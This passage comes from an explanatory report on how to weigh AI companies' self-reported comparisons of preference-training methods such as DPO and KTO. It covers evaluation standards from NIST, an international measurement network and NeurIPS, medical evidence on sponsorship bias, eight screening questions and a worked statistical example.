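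An author's employer is a poor guide to independence. Gorbatovski and colleagues at T-Tech compared eight methods, none of them their own. The comparison from Google Research included Spangher's own method, DRO, but DRO ranked near the middle, which is some evidence that the stake did not distort the ranking. Yoon and colleagues all work at universities, but they had more to gain from a low SimPO score than either company team had from any result it published.

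## Standards for weighing a company's own evaluation

Readers who cannot repeat a company's result depend on what the company discloses about it. Several bodies now publish standards for reporting AI tests, but a company does not have to follow them when it announces on its own website that its training method beats another.

### Government guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers how to define what a test should measure, run the test, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

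*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers. NIST also cautions that automated tests suit structured, verifiable tasks better than subjective ones. This caution applies to the win rates used to compare DPO and KTO, since preferring one chat answer to another is subjective.

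The draft also encourages evaluators to report results for each test item and to release transcripts, which would let outsiders re-score a model's answers. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers support releasing transcripts and want evaluators to run every test several times. They describe the draft's statistics as covering two sources of chance, the choice of test items and the randomness in a model's answers. A claim about a training method also depends on a third source, random variation between training runs.

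In a separate document, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The second has a wider margin of error because the estimate also depends on which questions were chosen for the test. A company can quote the narrower margin if it claims only a score on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, but not if it claims its method is better in general.

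*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detailed advice to outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies representing nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, check a model judge against human verdicts, and preregister, which means agreeing on the plan before testing. They should also adjust prompts and settings on separate data from that used for the final score. The Network calls neglecting this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

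The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the test items for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score. On AlpacaEval 2, that would leave only 161 to 242 prompts for the final score, and the 95% interval around a 50% win rate would widen from ±3.5 points to between ±6.3 and ±7.7. A company comparing training methods would do better to choose its settings on prompts from another source and keep all 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts for the final score.

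The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. As the International Network notes, its safety chapter requires companies to make their model evaluations reproducible and to show that the results are valid both within the test and outside it. But signing the code is voluntary, and the chapter deals with severe risks from the most capable models, so it would not cover an announcement about KTO.

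### Shared records

Another approach is to give all results the same format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard file that records who ran a test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. Contributors can also add every prompt and answer. Such details can explain large differences in scores. For example, LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because the testers used different software.

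Contributors may leave out what they don't know, so the database can include older results. Nobody can alter a record once it has been accepted, and corrections appear separately. With such a record, readers could have followed OpenAI's changes to the GPT-6 Astra scores without comparing archived web pages.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Evaluation Cards* to measure how much evaluators disclose. In 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the sampling temperature or the maximum answer length. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers none. Part of that gap may come from how the database collects results, because testing software logs these settings automatically and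 company announcements often omit them.

Reuel and colleagues found no links to preregistered plans. They flag missing information but give no grades and set no pass mark, so a company that leaves fields empty loses only some credibility. They list earlier checklists, including BetterBench, which covers the quality of benchmarks, and note that people have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand.

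### Conference rules

Conferences have more power to enforce standards because they can reject a paper. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a completed checklist with every submission. In several items relevant to claims about training methods, authors state how they chose settings such as the learning rate, whether they provide code for the comparison methods as well as their own, and which sources of random variation their error bars include.

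They also state how much computing time the whole project took, including failed experiments. This can reveal selective reporting. If one training run takes 48 GPU-hours and the project used 5,000, the team could have made about 100 runs, even if its results table lists only 12.

NeurIPS accepts "no" as an answer on its paper checklist when authors justify it, for instance because error bars would take too much computation or the code is proprietary. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for leading language-processing conferences, has a similar checklist in its submission form, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several. Neither checklist applies to a company's blog post.

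The table shows how far three of these standards cover what a reader needs to know about a training method.

| Information | International Network | Batzner and colleagues | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the team tuned each method | Not covered | No standard field | Yes |
| How many settings it tried | Yes, for test settings | No standard field | Partly, through computing time |
| Whether the judge agrees with people | Yes | No standard field | Not covered |
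| Whether the judge is related to the labeller | Not covered | No standard field | Not covered |
| Margin of error | Yes | Optional | Yes, or a reason for omitting it |
| Variation between training runs | Not covered | No standard field | Authors state whether error bars include it |
| Individual answers | Evaluators keep them | Optional | Not covered |

A company could follow all three and never mention that its judge and its data labeller belong to the same model family.

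### What sponsorship does to medical studies

Medical researchers have studied for decades whether a sponsor's financial stake affects results. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. A risk ratio is the rate of an outcome in the sponsored studies divided by its rate in the others.

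| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that match the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 unsponsored studies favoured the product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did. If bias explains the whole excess, about one in five favourable sponsored results (0.27/1.27 = 21%) would have been unfavourable without the sponsor. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

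Ordinary quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Even a perfectly blinded trial can compare a new drug with a poor dose of the old one, just as a carefully run benchmark can compare a new method with a badly tuned version of DPO.

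The ratio of 1.27 describes how often results are favourable, so a reader can't use it to work out how many points to take off a company's win rate. Selection could also be worse in AI than in drug research. An AI company can train a dozen models in a week and publish the best, which a drug company can't do with large trials. Drug companies must also register many of their trials in advance. On the other hand, outsiders can retrain KTO for a few thousand dollars, while repeating a drug trial requires new patients and often years of work.

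The comparison group also differs from the one in drug research. Many drug studies without industry funding come from researchers who did not invent the drug, but the first result for a preference-based method nearly always comes from its inventors, whoever employs them. Comparing inventors with outsiders would therefore be more informative than comparing companies with universities.

### Eight questions, in order

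The questions below progress from those a company's announcement usually answers to those only its files or an outside experiment can answer. A bad answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What exactly does the company claim? A claim that names the models, the test and the margin deserves more confidence, because someone could show that it is wrong. Chan argues that specific benchmark claims in AI companies' press releases are almost always correct, while the headlines often mislead. "Matches or exceeds" with no stated margin is hard to refute with anything short of a clear defeat.

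2. What is the comparison method, and who tuned it? An equally thorough search for both methods raises confidence. Default settings lower it, because neglecting the comparison method can only help the new one. An outdated opponent has the same effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with GPT-4's scores from a year earlier. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

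3. Which data did the company use? A lead that appears on several datasets is more convincing, since PPO and DPO changed places on truthfulness when only the preference data changed. If the training data and test prompts come from one source, the lead may not survive elsewhere.

4. How is the judge related to the data? A test with an answer key avoids the problem, and human verdicts reduce it. A judge from the labeller's model family lowers confidence because of preference leakage.

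5. How large is the uncertainty? An interval for the difference between the methods, based on several training runs, is best. A missing interval is less serious than it looks, since a reader who knows the number of prompts can estimate the sampling error. Nobody can estimate the variation between training runs from a single run.

6. How many variants did the company try? This includes models, settings and benchmarks. A final score on prompts that played no part in the choice removes the problem. If the company gives no number, the reader cannot correct for selection at all.

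7. What has the company released? Saved answers, weights and code raise confidence even before anyone uses them, because the company has made it easy for others to catch an error.

8. Has anyone else got the same result? A confirmation counts most when the outsiders tuned both methods and had no rival method to promote. The lack of one is weak evidence against a claim, because outsiders rarely check. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of their pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party.

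A badly tuned comparison method can account for the whole lead, even if the other seven answers are good, so the answers can't be added up into a total score.

### A worked example

Suppose a company announces that its new method wins 58% of direct comparisons with DPO on 805 prompts. According to the small print, the company trained 12 configurations and reports the best one, ran DPO at default settings, and used a judge from the same model family as the model that labelled the training data. The company has released nothing, and no outsider has tested the method.

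| Source of doubt | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Standard error of about 1.8 points |
| Reporting the best of 12 | Up to about 2.9 points, on average |
| Luck in training | Unknown, with one run per configuration |
| DPO at default settings | Unknown |
| Judge related to the labeller | Unknown |

With a standard error of 1.76 points, 58% is about 4.5 standard errors above a tie. If all 12 configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score 1.63 standard errors too high on average. Removing that leaves

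$$58 - 1.63 \times 1.76 \approx 55.1\%$$

This is a cautious correction, because every configuration faced the same prompts and some may really be better than others.

Luck in the choice of prompts cannot explain the whole lead. If all 12 configurations had a true win rate of 50%, the best would score below 54.6% in 95 out of 100 such tests. Luck in training is harder to rule out. The best of 12 equal configurations would reach 58% about one time in 20 if retraining alone made the win rate vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. DPO's mathematics scores varied by nearly that much in Li's experiments, although that was a different kind of test.

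The untuned DPO is a bigger problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a tuned version of DPO would erase the new method's corrected lead if it beat the default version in about 55% of comparisons. Readers can't tell from the announcement how likely that is.

The judge's effect is just as uncertain. Both methods learned from the same labels, so the judge may favour both. But the company used this judge to choose among 12 versions of its own method, so the new method had 12 chances to match the judge's preferences and DPO had only one. In the leakage experiments with DPO, changing the judge moved the win rate by roughly five points, about as much as the corrected lead. Those models had learned from different labels, however, so the result shows only that such an effect could matter here.

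Other doubts can't be quantified either. The company may have tried more than 12 configurations, or run other benchmarks and lost on them. The new method may also produce longer answers, which the judge may prefer, or it may work only with this starting model. Any probability for these would be a guess, and subtracting guesses from 58% would produce a figure that looks more precise than it is.

The announcement is therefore strong evidence that this judge rates one particular model above one particular DPO model, but only weak evidence that the method is better than DPO. A buyer could reasonably shortlist the new method for testing, but should not pay extra for it yet.

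The company could settle much of this cheaply. An unrelated judge could compare the saved answers in both orders for about $1.60, at $0.001 per verdict. The company could also train 12 configurations of DPO for about $1,150, at $96 a run, then compare the best version of each method on new prompts. If it refused even to share the saved answers, readers would have reason to trust the claim less, because sharing them costs almost nothing.

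### Objections to strict standards

Strict standards favour large companies, which can afford repeated training runs, thorough searches and human judges. They also burden independent evaluators. Epoch AI notes that unreliable access to models especially slows hobbyists and academics. The International Network leaves open which of its practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

The most useful facts in the worked example were the number of configurations, DPO's settings and the judge's relation to the labeller, all of which a company of any size can disclose for free. It is reasonable to require five training runs per method for a claim of general superiority, but a small company can avoid that expense by claiming less, for example that its model did better than one DPO model on one test. Accepting incomplete reports also has a drawback, since a large company can use the exception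 for proprietary code as easily as a small one.

University researchers have a stake too, because a paper usually attracts more attention when its method wins. NeurIPS accepts papers on negative results but tells authors that the bar "is expected to be high". In 2026 it is also trying out an official track for replications, and the *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites both successful and failed ones. The track covers only papers published since 2025, which excludes the original DPO, KTO and SimPO papers.

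This is a good reason to ask the same eight questions of everyone who invents a method, but it does not show that commercial interests are harmless. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were more often favourable than studies without industry funding, though many of the researchers without such funding presumably also wanted publishable results. In medicine, at least, a sponsor's stake seems to add bias beyond the ordinary wish to publish.

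The strongest practical objection to ignoring a company's result is that it may be the only evidence a buyer has. Even a biased measurement contains some information, especially when the lead is large. How much evidence a buyer needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. Trying a free method for an afternoon requires little, while rebuilding a product around it requires much more.

A buyer can also run a small test on prompts from its own customers. If a model trained with the new method truly won 58% of comparisons with the buyer's current model, about 310 prompts would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. For a true win rate of 55%, the test would need about 790. The test would show which of the two models does better on the buyer's own prompts, but not which training method is better in general. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports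 that NIST has drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations.
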